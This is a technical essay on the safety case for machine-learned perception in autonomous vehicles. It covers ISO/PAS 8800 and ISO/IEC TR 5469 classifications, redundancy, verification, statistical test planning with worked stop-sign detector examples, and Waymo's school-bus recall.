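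In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) consider it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently under an isolated environmental condition such as sun glare, which can blind a camera but not a radar. Redundancy is less reliable against software faults, calibration faults and combinations of faults. Their toolkit has 94 routines for injecting faults into recorded camera, lidar and radar data. The published examples show the corrupted data but not how often detectors fail together on it.

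### What each kind of diversity can remove

ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity and lists eight kinds, without saying how much each one helps. The evidence above and some simple cases suggest the following:

| Kind of diversity | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | One team's slips and misreadings | Mistakes that a hard problem invites from everyone, errors in a shared requirement |
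| Labelling rules | A gap in one rule, such as ignoring people on scooters | People whom no annotator can make out in the image |
| Problem formulation | Objects outside one network's list of classes, if the other network only marks occupied space | Objects too faint in a shared image |
| Training data | Gaps and wrong labels in one dataset | Situations that are rare in both datasets |
| Hardware | Faults in one type of chip | Everything both networks learned wrongly |
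| Sensors | Conditions that disable one sensor, such as glare | Hidden objects, shared power, clocks or calibration |
| Self-checks | Errors that one check overlooks | Confident errors that neither check detects |
| AI technology | Weaknesses peculiar to one type of model | Gaps in shared training data |

A lidar network and a camera network have different input data, but the same team may have labelled both datasets by the same rules. If those rules leave out people in wheelchairs, both networks may learn to ignore them.

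The technical report also allows developers to argue, partly from simulation, that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. However, simulation cannot rule out shared causes that nobody has modelled.

### What to measure before claiming independence

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that proving better-than-human perception directly would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent channels would reduce this to about 52 million, but an r of only 0.01 would raise it to about 37 billion. Proving that r is low enough to justify the smallest figure takes about as much data as the direct test. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion about software at NASA. They argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability such systems need, and that the other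 arguments for independence are too weak to accept it as an axiom.

A simple count shows why. Because r is roughly the share of failures that the channels have in common, testers can collect failures of one channel and check whether the other failed too. If they find no shared failures, they can claim with 95% confidence:

| Claim | Failures needed, none shared | Independent test cases at p = 10⁻³ |
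|---|---|---|
| r below 0.1 | 30 | 30,000 |
| r below 0.01 | 300 | 300,000 |
| r below 0.001 | 3,000 | 3 million |

The last row requires as many test cases as directly testing for a joint failure rate of one in a million, so the redundancy saves no testing. The first row requires a feasible number of cases and would justify relaxing each channel's requirement about tenfold. The sceptics are therefore right to doubt independence, but developers can still get a smaller benefit from redundancy if they measure it.

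The measurement is valid only if both channels are tested on the same events. Each event should be a whole approach to a pedestrian or sign, because errors persist from frame to frame. Testers also need separate results for darkness, rain, distance and other conditions that make detection hard for both channels. Faults in shared parts, such as a clock or a calibration file, may be too rare to appear in recordings, so testers have to inject them. The result applies only to the versions tested. If developers retrain the camera network on labels from the lidar network, they have to measure r again, because the camera network may have learned the lidar network's mistakes.

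## How do developers justify the AI technology they chose?

If a requirement remains allocated to a network, clause 10 of ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify that the AI technology they selected is capable of fulfilling it. "Capable" can mean different things depending on whether a trained model exists yet.

### Capability before and after training

Before training, developers have no model to test, so they can only argue that a type of model is suitable. The weakest argument is that some setting of the weights would meet the requirement. This is true of most large networks but supports the choice very little, because training may never find those weights. A useful argument also claims that the inputs contain the necessary information, that the available data is enough for a network to learn to extract it, and that developers will be able to check the result.

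Developers can rule out a technology early if its input lacks the information it needs. SR3 allows the stop-sign detector a position error of 1.2 metres. Suppose the camera image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees. A sign 75 centimetres wide then spans about 16 pixels at 80 metres. If the car judges distance from the sign's apparent width, an error of 1.2 metres is 1.5%, so the network must measure the width to within a quarter of a pixel. If the pre-processing code shrinks each image to 640 pixels across, the sign is 5 pixels wide and the tolerance is less than a tenth of a pixel. More training is unlikely to achieve that precision. The developers need a lidar, a map or a different requirement, and they can find this out before labelling any images.

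After training, the claim is about one set of weights, which developers can test. Passing the tests shows that the technology was capable, at least under the test conditions, but failing is much weaker evidence that it was not, because better data or another training run might succeed. Clause 10 covers both the choice of technology and the training, so developers can begin with an argument about the kind of model and replace it with test results as they come in.

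### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, grades AI on two scales. The AI technology class describes how far safety methods can cover the technology:

- Class I: developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
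- Class III: existing standards do not work, and no known methods fill the gap.

The usage level describes how directly the AI affects a safety function. Most of the examples here are illustrative:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can make its decisions automatically | Network that triggers braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, makes no automatic decisions | Diagnostics |
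| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Tool that generates braking logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | Tool that suggests tests |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | AI that changes how often a safety system must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | Speech assistant with no access to the brakes |

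At levels A1 to C, developers can apply existing standards to Class I technology but must add further methods for Class II. For Class III, the 2024 technical report identified no set of properties and methods that would reduce risk enough. At level D, existing standards are sufficient for every class. This is also the only level at which a model may continue to learn during operation. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a network may be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

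A very small network can be Class I. Suppose developers train one to limit a battery's charging current I, in amperes, according to its temperature T in °C. It has two hidden units, each of which outputs zero until the temperature passes a threshold, and training produces

I = 50 − 2.0 × max(0, T − 25) + 2.1 × max(0, T − 50).

The requirement limits the current to 10 amperes at 45°C or above. The formula gives 10 amperes at 45°C and 0 at 50°C, then rises by 0.1 amperes per degree until it reaches 10 again at 150°C. This proves that the requirement is met at every temperature from 45°C to 150°C, and a range check can reject higher readings. The technical report lets developers treat a learned model as Class I once they have analysed and verified its parameters. The usage level is A1 because the network sets the limit itself. However, an engineer could have written this formula by hand, and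 networks that are harder to replace are rarely this easy to check.

The technical report includes an example of a deep perception network, a car's camera system, which it grades A1 and Class II. It lists seven properties that the network needs, including robustness, generalisation and a specification of what pedestrians look like. Considering these properties across the stages of collecting data, training and producing outputs gives twelve combinations to address. The example covers one of them, the specification of the training data, and lists manual curation and active learning (in which the model helps choose which images people label) as available methods. It is only an illustration, but it doesn't show that these methods would reduce the risk enough, which is what separates Class II from Class III.

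The stop-sign detector would get the same grades by the same reasoning, but whether it belongs in Class II depends on the target failure rate. Developers may have methods to show that a network misses at most one sign in 1,000, but none to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Under a strict reading of the definitions, the same network would be Class II in a system with the first target and Class III in a system with the second.

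The speech assistant in the table is clearly level D. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, claim the same level for a system with more influence. When hydrogen leaks while a ship is being refuelled, their models forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before it becomes flammable. A conventional controller triggers the emergency shutdown independently of these forecasts. Flehmig et al. argue that a faulty forecast may therefore cause unnecessary action but does not affect the shutdown.

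The forecasts, though, are meant to avoid shutdowns, and the technical report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system. Suppose leaks would trigger the shutdown ten times a year, and the shutdown fails once in 1,000 demands. That gives 0.01 dangerous failures a year. If the forecasts let operators prevent nine of the ten demands, the rate drops to 0.001. If the acceptable limit is 0.02, the ship is safe enough without the forecasts, and level C fits. If the limit is 0.005, the ship meets it only with the forecasts, so the AI is in effect part of a safety function. The level matters because a Class III technology is acceptable only at level D.

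ISO and IEC are working on a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in what BSI describes as a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts. On 6 May 2024, ISO and IEC ended the original project, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, and registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, developers are to use Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards. Comments on a committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described the standard as under development in October 2026, so Class III has no published remedy yet.

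### What older standards recommend

IEC 61508 is the general functional safety standard for electronic systems, and many industry standards derive from it. It grades rigour by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, point out that the standard's software part, IEC 61508-3, does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make a system less predictable, harder to understand and harder to verify. *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1.

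The entry's full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) interprets it as covering only AI that corrects or reconfigures a control system after a fault. The standard's description assumes rules that engineers can derive from a specification and check against it, which fits older expert systems better than trained networks. A pedestrian detector is arguably outside the entry, but this doesn't help its developers much because the objections about predictability and verification apply even more strongly to the detector. The entry is under review for future editions.

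Rail has a similar rule. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the former software standard, EN 50128, accepted AI only at SIL 0 and did not recommend it at higher levels. Its replacement is EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), from CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards. The new standard has an entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", according to the Estonian standards body, EVS, so the narrow reading is harder to defend there. At Basic Integrity, the lowest grade, the entry is a dash, which means no recommendation either way.

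CENELEC's draft amendment *Railway Applications* (2026) reached the enquiry stage in April 2026 and is planned for publication in April 2027. DIN's *Railway Applications* describes the amendment as giving guidance on AI-based tools without adding technical requirements. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not currently use AI where they need high safety integrity levels (SILs), such as for detecting obstacles on the track.

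Sovrano and Masetti found no mention of AI in ISO 26262. Car developers therefore don't have to argue against a recommendation against using AI, but they must justify their choice without a list of accepted AI techniques to cite.

### Grounds for a choice

A justification can draw on several grounds, and for each there is weaker evidence that developers can mistake for support:

| Ground | Supports capability | Weaker substitute |
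|---|---|---|
| Task can be specified | Written rule for correct outputs, including borderline cases | A class name such as "pedestrian" |
| Available data | Examples of each hazardous scenario and its variations | A large total number of images |
| Performance already achieved | Results on the same task in similar conditions | A high rank on a public benchmark |
| Robustness | Measured size of the disturbance a model tolerates | Use of noisy images in training |
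| Calibrated uncertainty | Confidence that matches the observed error rate | High confidence |
| Verifiability | Relevant property proved for a network of this size | Proof for a much smaller network |
| Interpretability | Engineers can predict outputs from the model's rules | A plausible-looking heat map |
| Run time | Worst-case time on the target chip | Average time on a server |
| Comparison with a non-AI method | Both methods tested against the same requirement | A statement that AI is the state of the art |

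An annex to the technical report lists robustness methods by how strict the requirement is. For lenient requirements, it lists general precautions such as cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. For stricter ones, it adds adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to cause errors. For the strictest, it adds evaluating the maximum safe radius, the largest disturbance to an input within which the output is guaranteed to stay the same. Developers who must meet a strict requirement should therefore check whether that radius can be calculated for the kind of network they plan to use.

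A model's uncertainty is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the detections to which it gives a confidence of 0.9 are correct. A monitor needs scores that are calibrated and also differ between good and bad outputs, including in fog and darkness. If a network gives every frame a score of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the monitor can't use that score to tell which frames are wrong.

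A network that is justified on other grounds may still run too slowly to use. At 30 mph, the stop-sign detector had about 27 frames to collect detections before braking had to start. If the network takes 150 milliseconds per frame on the car's chip, it processes fewer than seven frames a second and gets through only 18 in the same time. Developers may then speed up the network by reducing the precision of its weights or removing some of them. This changes the model, so they have to repeat the accuracy and robustness tests.

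Developers can justify using AI by comparing it with a non-AI method, as in the case of the hydrogen forecaster. Flehmig and colleagues explain that a physical simulation of the gas takes hours, while a leak develops over seconds and operators must decide within minutes. The simulation is more precise, but its results arrive too late to help, which is a strong reason to use a learned model.

Their accuracy argument is weaker. The average error in the forecast concentration is about 0.018, which they describe as approaching the sensors' precision of ±0.01. If these figures are fractions by volume, the average error is nearly half the 4% concentration at which hydrogen becomes flammable in air. The comparison with the sensors shows that the model performs well for its inputs, but an operator needs to know whether its forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish 3% from 5%.

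### What the stop-sign record supports

In the BSI example, the justification is spread over a development log. Hawkins chooses a YOLO ("you only look once") detector, a type of network that locates and classifies objects in a single pass. Hawkins justifies this choice by precedent, saying that such models have worked in autonomous driving before. This would be evidence of capability if the earlier systems had met a requirement like SR1 on similar roads, but Hawkins cites no such result and acknowledges that these detectors are known to generalise poorly in open-world settings.

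The developers continue training a network from an autonomous truck instead of starting from random weights. This saves time and money, and Hawkins argues that the driving scenes are similar enough not to compromise the requirements. The developers could show this by training a second model from scratch and comparing the two, but the example has no such comparison. The truck's training images also influence the new detector, but the data validation covers only the new dataset. If the truck's images had labelling errors, some of the effects could remain in the new detector.

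The new images were taken in Germany with a different camera, while the car is meant for British roads. Hawkins reports that the two cameras have the same resolution and comparable performance, and that the developers removed signs not found in Britain. This supports the relevance of the data, but most signs stand to the right of the road in Germany and to the left in Britain, and a network can learn to associate signs with one side. Mirroring the images would put the signs on the correct side but reverse the word "STOP".

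Developers get their strongest evidence by training many candidate models and keeping those that meet MLR1 and MLR2 on internal test data. If some pass, the technology can apparently reach the required score. But the evidence is weaker when there are many candidates, because one is more likely to pass by chance. Suppose developers train 50 models whose true score is 0.88, and chance variation in the test has a standard deviation of 0.01. Each model has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 0.90, so there is a 68% chance that at least one will pass if the variations are independent. The real probability would be lower because the models share test images, but developers still need fresh data to confirm the result. Hawkins uses a verification set made by people outside the development team for this. Even a confirmed pass supports only the mAP requirement, and meeting that requirement does not guarantee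 SR1 to SR3.

Finally, the developers choose a Pareto-optimal model, meaning that no other candidate makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. There are usually several such models. These four candidates are illustrative:

| Candidate | Frames with a missed sign (SR1 allows 5%) | Empty frames with a false sign (SR2 needs under 1%) | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2% | 3% | Yes |
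| X | 4% | 0.8% | Yes |
| Y | 8% | 0.2% | Yes |
| Z | 5% | 1.5% | No, X is better on both |

Only X meets both requirements. If training had not produced X, the other three models would all be Pareto-optimal and none would be acceptable. The method helps developers discard inferior models, but every set of candidates has a Pareto-optimal member, however bad the candidates are. Hawkins does say that developers must consider how missing a sign or detecting a false one would affect the vehicle, which is the safety part of the choice, and that they must plot the two error rates separately instead of as a single mAP.

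The record doesn't compare the network with a non-AI method. An obvious candidate would be a map of known stop signs, perhaps combined with a simple search for red octagons. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must consider whether the chosen technology is capable, but they don't have to show that nothing simpler would work. Without that comparison, though, the record can't show that a network was worth the difficulty of assuring it.

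### Should developers prefer models they can understand?

IEC 61508 aims for properties such as simplicity and predictability, which favour models that engineers can understand. A learned model may even qualify as Class I if engineers can fully understand how it works. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that interpretable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones when the data is structured and the inputs are meaningful. She also argues that explanations added to an opaque model afterwards can misrepresent how it works.

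Sovrano and Masetti give the usual reply that methods built on explicit rules can be explainable by design but may not match the best neural networks. The technical report describes a frequent trade-off between explainability and performance. It adds that supposedly readable models may not stay readable, because decision trees for real applications quickly become too complex to understand. It also mentions that some algorithms search for much smaller trees, which defenders of interpretable models can cite in response.

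Developers can get some of both by training a simple model to imitate a complex one, or by studying a network to find the rule it has learned and then writing that rule as ordinary software. Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, help developers find mistakes to fix, such as a detector recognising stop signs by the pole. But a sensible-looking map is not enough to justify safety, because other parts of the network may behave differently.

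Part of the disagreement is about whether to judge a model by its true failure rate or by the rate that developers can demonstrate. Suppose a component may fail in at most 0.5% of cases. Engineers can show by analysis that an interpretable model fails in 0.4%. An opaque model has a true failure rate of 0.1%, but it has passed only 500 tests without a failure, which supports a claim of 0.6% with 95% confidence. Only the interpretable model qualifies, even though the opaque one would hurt fewer people. Another 100 tests without a failure would be enough for the opaque model to qualify. If the requirement were 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, however, developers could not practically run enough tests to show that the model meets it.

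The case for interpretable models is therefore strongest when the inputs are few and meaningful and the target is too strict to verify by testing, as with the charging limit. Interpretable models are hardest to justify for camera images, because individual pixels mean little and there may be no interpretable model that is accurate enough.

### How far formal verification scales

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a region. It can make a network acceptable even if it remains opaque, but the effort grows quickly with the network's size. The charging network has two units, each on or off, so it has at most four cases to check. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

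Verification tools avoid most of these cases by showing that many units cannot switch within the region of interest. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks with 300 hidden units and five inputs for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters. The technical report still concludes that formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system, and that robustness guarantees are hard to extend to large networks of mixed design.

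Besides the size of the network, part of the difficulty is stating what to prove. Engineers could state a property of the collision-avoidance system in terms of distances and speeds, but there is no such definition of a stop sign in terms of pixel values. Proofs for image networks therefore usually cover small changes to one given image. Suppose a proof shows that the network still finds the sign if each pixel changes by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels. In the next frame, a tenth of a second later, the car is 1.3 metres closer and the sign is about a quarter of a pixel wider. If the sign differs from its background by 100 levels, the pixels along its edges change by about 13, so the proof doesn't cover that frame.

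Other proofs cover a realistic disturbance such as haze, which a single number can describe. The haze check in the stop-sign example uses DeepCert, which combines testing with formal verification. Hawkins reports that the chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. That score is an average, so the network may still miss the sign in a particular image.

The check was meant to show that the detector copes with fog at least as well as a competent driver. If a level of 0.5 means that half of each pixel's brightness comes from haze, it corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away, according to the standard formula for contrast in fog. At a visibility of 100 metres, the level would be 0.91. A driver could still just make out the sign, but the result does not show that the detector would.

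## What evidence shows that the requirement is met, and what if it is not?

The simplest evidence that a network meets a limit on failures is a long run of tests in which it never fails. Suppose a detector misses each stop sign with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n signs without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. Testers want that chance to be no more than some small number a, so that a detector that breaks the limit would rarely pass. This gives

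n = ln(1/a)/p.

For 95% confidence, a is 0.05. Since ln 20 is very nearly 3, testers need about 3/p tests without a failure.

If the car may miss one stop sign in 10,000, the test needs 30,000 signs. With a sign every two miles, as in the earlier example, a test fleet would have to drive 60,000 miles, which is feasible. Testing the lane-centring car's limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour would take 300 million hours of driving. The robotaxi company Waymo was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). If its cars averaged 20 mph, which is a guess, that is 100,000 hours a week, and a fleet driving that much would need about 58 years to finish the test.

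A detector that only just meets the requirement, missing one sign in 10,000, has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 signs without a miss. To have a 90% chance, its miss rate would have to be about 28 times lower. Testers can allow for one miss by raising the number of signs to about 47,000, but they have to decide this beforehand. If they extend the test whenever the detector fails, the result no longer provides 95% confidence.

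The stop-sign dataset is small by this measure. The developers set aside a fifth of its roughly 1,200 images per type of sign for internal testing. Even if all 240 or so test images showed different stop signs and the detector found every one, the result would support only the claim that the miss rate is at most 1.25%, which is not enough to meet the illustrative limit of 0.2% derived earlier.

### Why 30,000 frames are not 30,000 tests

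Testers can collect 30,000 frames much more easily than 30,000 signs, for example by filming 500 signs for 60 frames each. But errors tend to persist from one frame to the next. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If n frames come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between errors within a group, the frames are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. For the 500 signs, this gives:

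| r | Effective number of frames | Error rate per frame that a test without errors supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 4,348 | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 984 | 0.30% |
| 0.9 | 555 | 0.54% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.60% |

A faster camera would help very little, because ten times as many frames of the same signs would raise the effective number at r = 0.5 only from 984 to 998.

Testers can only estimate r from errors, so a test without errors provides no information about it. The safe course is then to count each sign once. Even that may overstate the evidence if the team filmed all 500 signs in one town during one dry week. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats the dependence as a second unknown. Its model includes both the failure rate and a separate probability that a failure follows a failure. Assessors state how confident they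 are that successive runs are dependent.

### Does the test resemble the road?

The 3/p rule also assumes that the tested signs are a random sample of those the car will meet. Verification data usually isn't a random sample. Paterson and colleagues expect it to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, so a miss rate measured on it can't be taken as the miss rate on the road.

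Testers can estimate the miss rate in ordinary driving by testing each condition separately and weighting the results by how often the car meets it. Suppose fog affects 1% of signs, and engineers allocate half of the allowed 10⁻⁴ miss rate to fog. The detector may then miss up to 0.5% of foggy signs, which testers can check with 600 of them. For the other signs, the limit is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which takes about 59,000 signs to check. Collecting 600 foggy signs on purpose is far quicker than waiting for them, since a car in ordinary driving would have to pass about 60,000 signs to find that many.

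The result then depends on fog affecting only 1% of signs. If the operator moves the cars to a city where fog affects 2% of signs, a detector that only just met both limits now misses 1.5 signs in 10,000 and no longer meets the requirement, even though the network is unchanged.

### What prior knowledge can add

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it, but the 3/p rule does not use this knowledge. Bayesian statistics can include it, but normally needs a complete probability distribution for the failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) instead. Assessors state only what they can defend, such as a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Of the distributions that fit this statement,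 the calculation uses the one that least supports the claim that the requirement is met.

For a claim that the rate is below p, at confidence c, with no failures, their result simplifies to

n ≈ ln[(c/(1 − c)) × ((1 − θ)/θ)]/(p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the claim that automated cars cause no more fatal events per mile than human drivers, who caused 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile in the United States in 2013. The goal is a rate 100 times lower.

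| Approach | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Classical, no prior knowledge | 275 million |
| CBI, 90% confident beforehand that the goal is met | 69 million |
| CBI, 10% confident beforehand | 476 million |

The assessor needs fewer test miles because they start out confident. Confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, and 95% is 19 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double the odds. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no test miles. The argument therefore depends mostly on what justified the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could be a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. It is hard to see what would justify starting at 90% for a network on its own.

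Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) does not make the strictest targets practical to demonstrate either. Even with 90% prior confidence in a goal of 10⁻¹⁰, supporting the limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour takes about 75 million hours. CBI also requires much more evidence after a failure. Supporting a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ after one fatality takes 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely.

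The records also have to be detailed enough to show what kind of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that fails once after a long run of correct decisions. If the log doesn't show whether the monitor raised a false alarm or missed a danger, a finite number of further correct decisions restores the assessor's confidence. If the log shows a false alarm, confidence may never recover, however many correct decisions follow, because a sceptic can hold that a good monitor would fail only by missing dangers. The vaguer record therefore supports the more optimistic conclusion, even though the assessor is being "conservative" in both cases. Evidence that even a good monitor sometimes fails in each way resolves this problem.

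### Did the stop-sign detector pass in fog?

The independent team that made the stop-sign verification dataset looked for difficult cases. Hawkins explains that they added images from the extremes of each condition, and combinations that are hard for human drivers or for earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where they had no real photographs of a case, they altered existing photographs. Even so, the haze check described earlier supports the required score only up to a haze level of 0.5.

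MLR2 requires that score in "high" fog but doesn't define "high" numerically. Paterson and colleagues, who call the same plot an illustrative example, say the result is good enough only if a haze level of 0.5 is more than the car would meet in normal operation. By the fog formula used earlier, a sign reaches that level at a distance of about 0.23 times the visibility. When visibility is 100 metres, that is 23 metres, which is less than the 43 metres a car at 30 mph needs to stop.

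So if "high" includes fog that thick, the developers have not shown that the detector meets MLR2. It might still detect a sign at 30 metres by a margin that the average score doesn't show, but the developers have to prove that it meets the requirement. To support their comparison with a competent driver, they would also need to test drivers on the same images. Neither account reports such a test, or a separate score for fog combined with darkness and hidden signs.

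### Reporting a requirement that is only partly met

As Hawkins restates it, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify when the AI system does not fully conform to its safety requirements, or fulfils them for only a limited part of the input space, and to report either case to the team developing the encompassing system. They must also record the known insufficiencies and the part of the input space where each occurs.

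The vehicle's engineers can use a reported limit such as "not shown to detect stop signs beyond a quarter of the visibility", provided that the car can estimate visibility. "Fails above haze 0.5" is less useful because it describes an altered image, and a car has no instrument that measures that value. The code that prepares the images might help, because Hawkins allows it to reject unsuitable images and trigger a safe state in the larger system.

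Reporting does not make the requirement go away. Somebody still has to choose what to do, and there are five main options:

| Response | In the fog example | What developers must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict operation | Slow down or stop as visibility falls | The car notices the fog in time and can reach a safe state |
| Add a measure | Check a map of known stop signs | Gaps in the map rarely coincide with the camera's misses |
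| Reallocate the budget | Allow the detector more misses and another part fewer | The other part meets its stricter limit |
| Retrain | Add foggy images | The new network meets every requirement, including in clear weather |
| Change the technology | Use another kind of model or sensor | The new choice is capable, starting from the beginning |

Hawkins gives the first as an example of renegotiating the requirements, with the car operating only up to a certain level of fog. It needn't mean parking. Suppose the car takes a second to collect detections and a second to react, then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. The highest speed at which it can stop for a sign it first detects at haze 0.5 is:

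| Visibility | Distance at which haze reaches 0.5 | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 350 m | 81 m | 38 mph |
| 200 m | 46 m | 26 mph |
| 100 m | 23 m | 16 mph |
| 50 m | 12 m | 10 mph |

A car doing 16 mph on a faster road is itself a hazard, so it should not be there when visibility falls below some limit. Restricting where and when the car can drive is still the quickest response because the network does not have to change. In 2026, Waymo temporarily limited where its cars could drive after some passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones, and then recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Authorities can also impose restrictions, as California did when it banned robotaxis from freeways. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*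 (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes two further recalls that November, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

Reallocation works only for small shortfalls. Suppose the 10⁻⁴ budget is split equally between the detector and the software that tracks signs and decides when to brake. If tests support 8 × 10⁻⁵ for the detector and 10⁻⁵ for the software, the total is within budget and engineers can change the split. Supporting the software's new figure takes 300,000 runs without a failure. But if heavy fog affects 1% of signs and the detector misses half of those, the misses come to 5 × 10⁻³ of all signs. That is 50 times the whole budget, so changing the split can't make up the shortfall.

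A map could reduce the combined miss rate in fog to 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the budget, if it lacks one sign in 100 and its gaps are unrelated to fog. It would help least with temporary signs at roadworks, which are missing from the map more often than other signs.

Retraining deals with the cause but requires the most new evidence. A network that has learned from more foggy images may have become worse at faded signs in sunshine, so testers must repeat all the tests. They also need new verification images if the developers studied the old failures to fix them. Changing the technology makes sense when retraining keeps failing because of a problem that more data can't fix, such as fog that leaves too little contrast in the image. For this detector, it is probably sensible to restrict speed at once, then add the map, and retrain while both protections are in place.

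### When an update reopens the allocation

Test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies this limit when test results are used to support a reliability claim. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains that continual improvement makes a model behave differently from the version engineers tested.

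Evidence from an earlier version keeps some value if there is reason to think the new version is no worse, but less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the claim in the table above, and is then updated. If assessors are 99% confident that the update did no harm, the new version needs another 19 million fatality-free miles. If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version needed, because a weaker belief that the update did no harm has replaced a strong belief that the goal was met.

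Waymo's school-bus recall shows how an update can break a requirement it was not meant to affect. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped. Waymo's software had for some time included a feature to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, the software then sometimes treated cars that had stopped for a bus as obstructing it, and the cars drove on.

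Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. The filing doesn't say whether the prediction method was a neural network. In either case, a test of the predictions alone could have shown an improvement and missed the hazard, which arose from how another feature used them. Engineers therefore had to reconsider which part was responsible for keeping the car still.

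Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating at certain times. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (5 December 2025) reports that Waymo considered its software fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service.

That was 18 days after the roll-out ended, which was probably too soon to show much under the 3/p rule. Twelve citations in about seven weeks, at two million miles a week, is roughly 0.85 per million miles. Showing that the rate had fallen at all would take 3.5 million miles without a citation, or under two weeks of driving. Showing a tenfold fall would take 35 million miles, or about four months, and miles driven during school holidays wouldn't count. Restricting the cars at school times would have covered the period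 until enough miles had been driven.

More violations followed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

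The November fix could not have prevented this, because the error was made by a person whom the design had given part of the duty. That person needs a share of the budget, like any other component. If cars asked for help at one bus in 20, and assistants were wrong one time in 100, the cars would wrongly pass one bus in 2,000 even with perfect software.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

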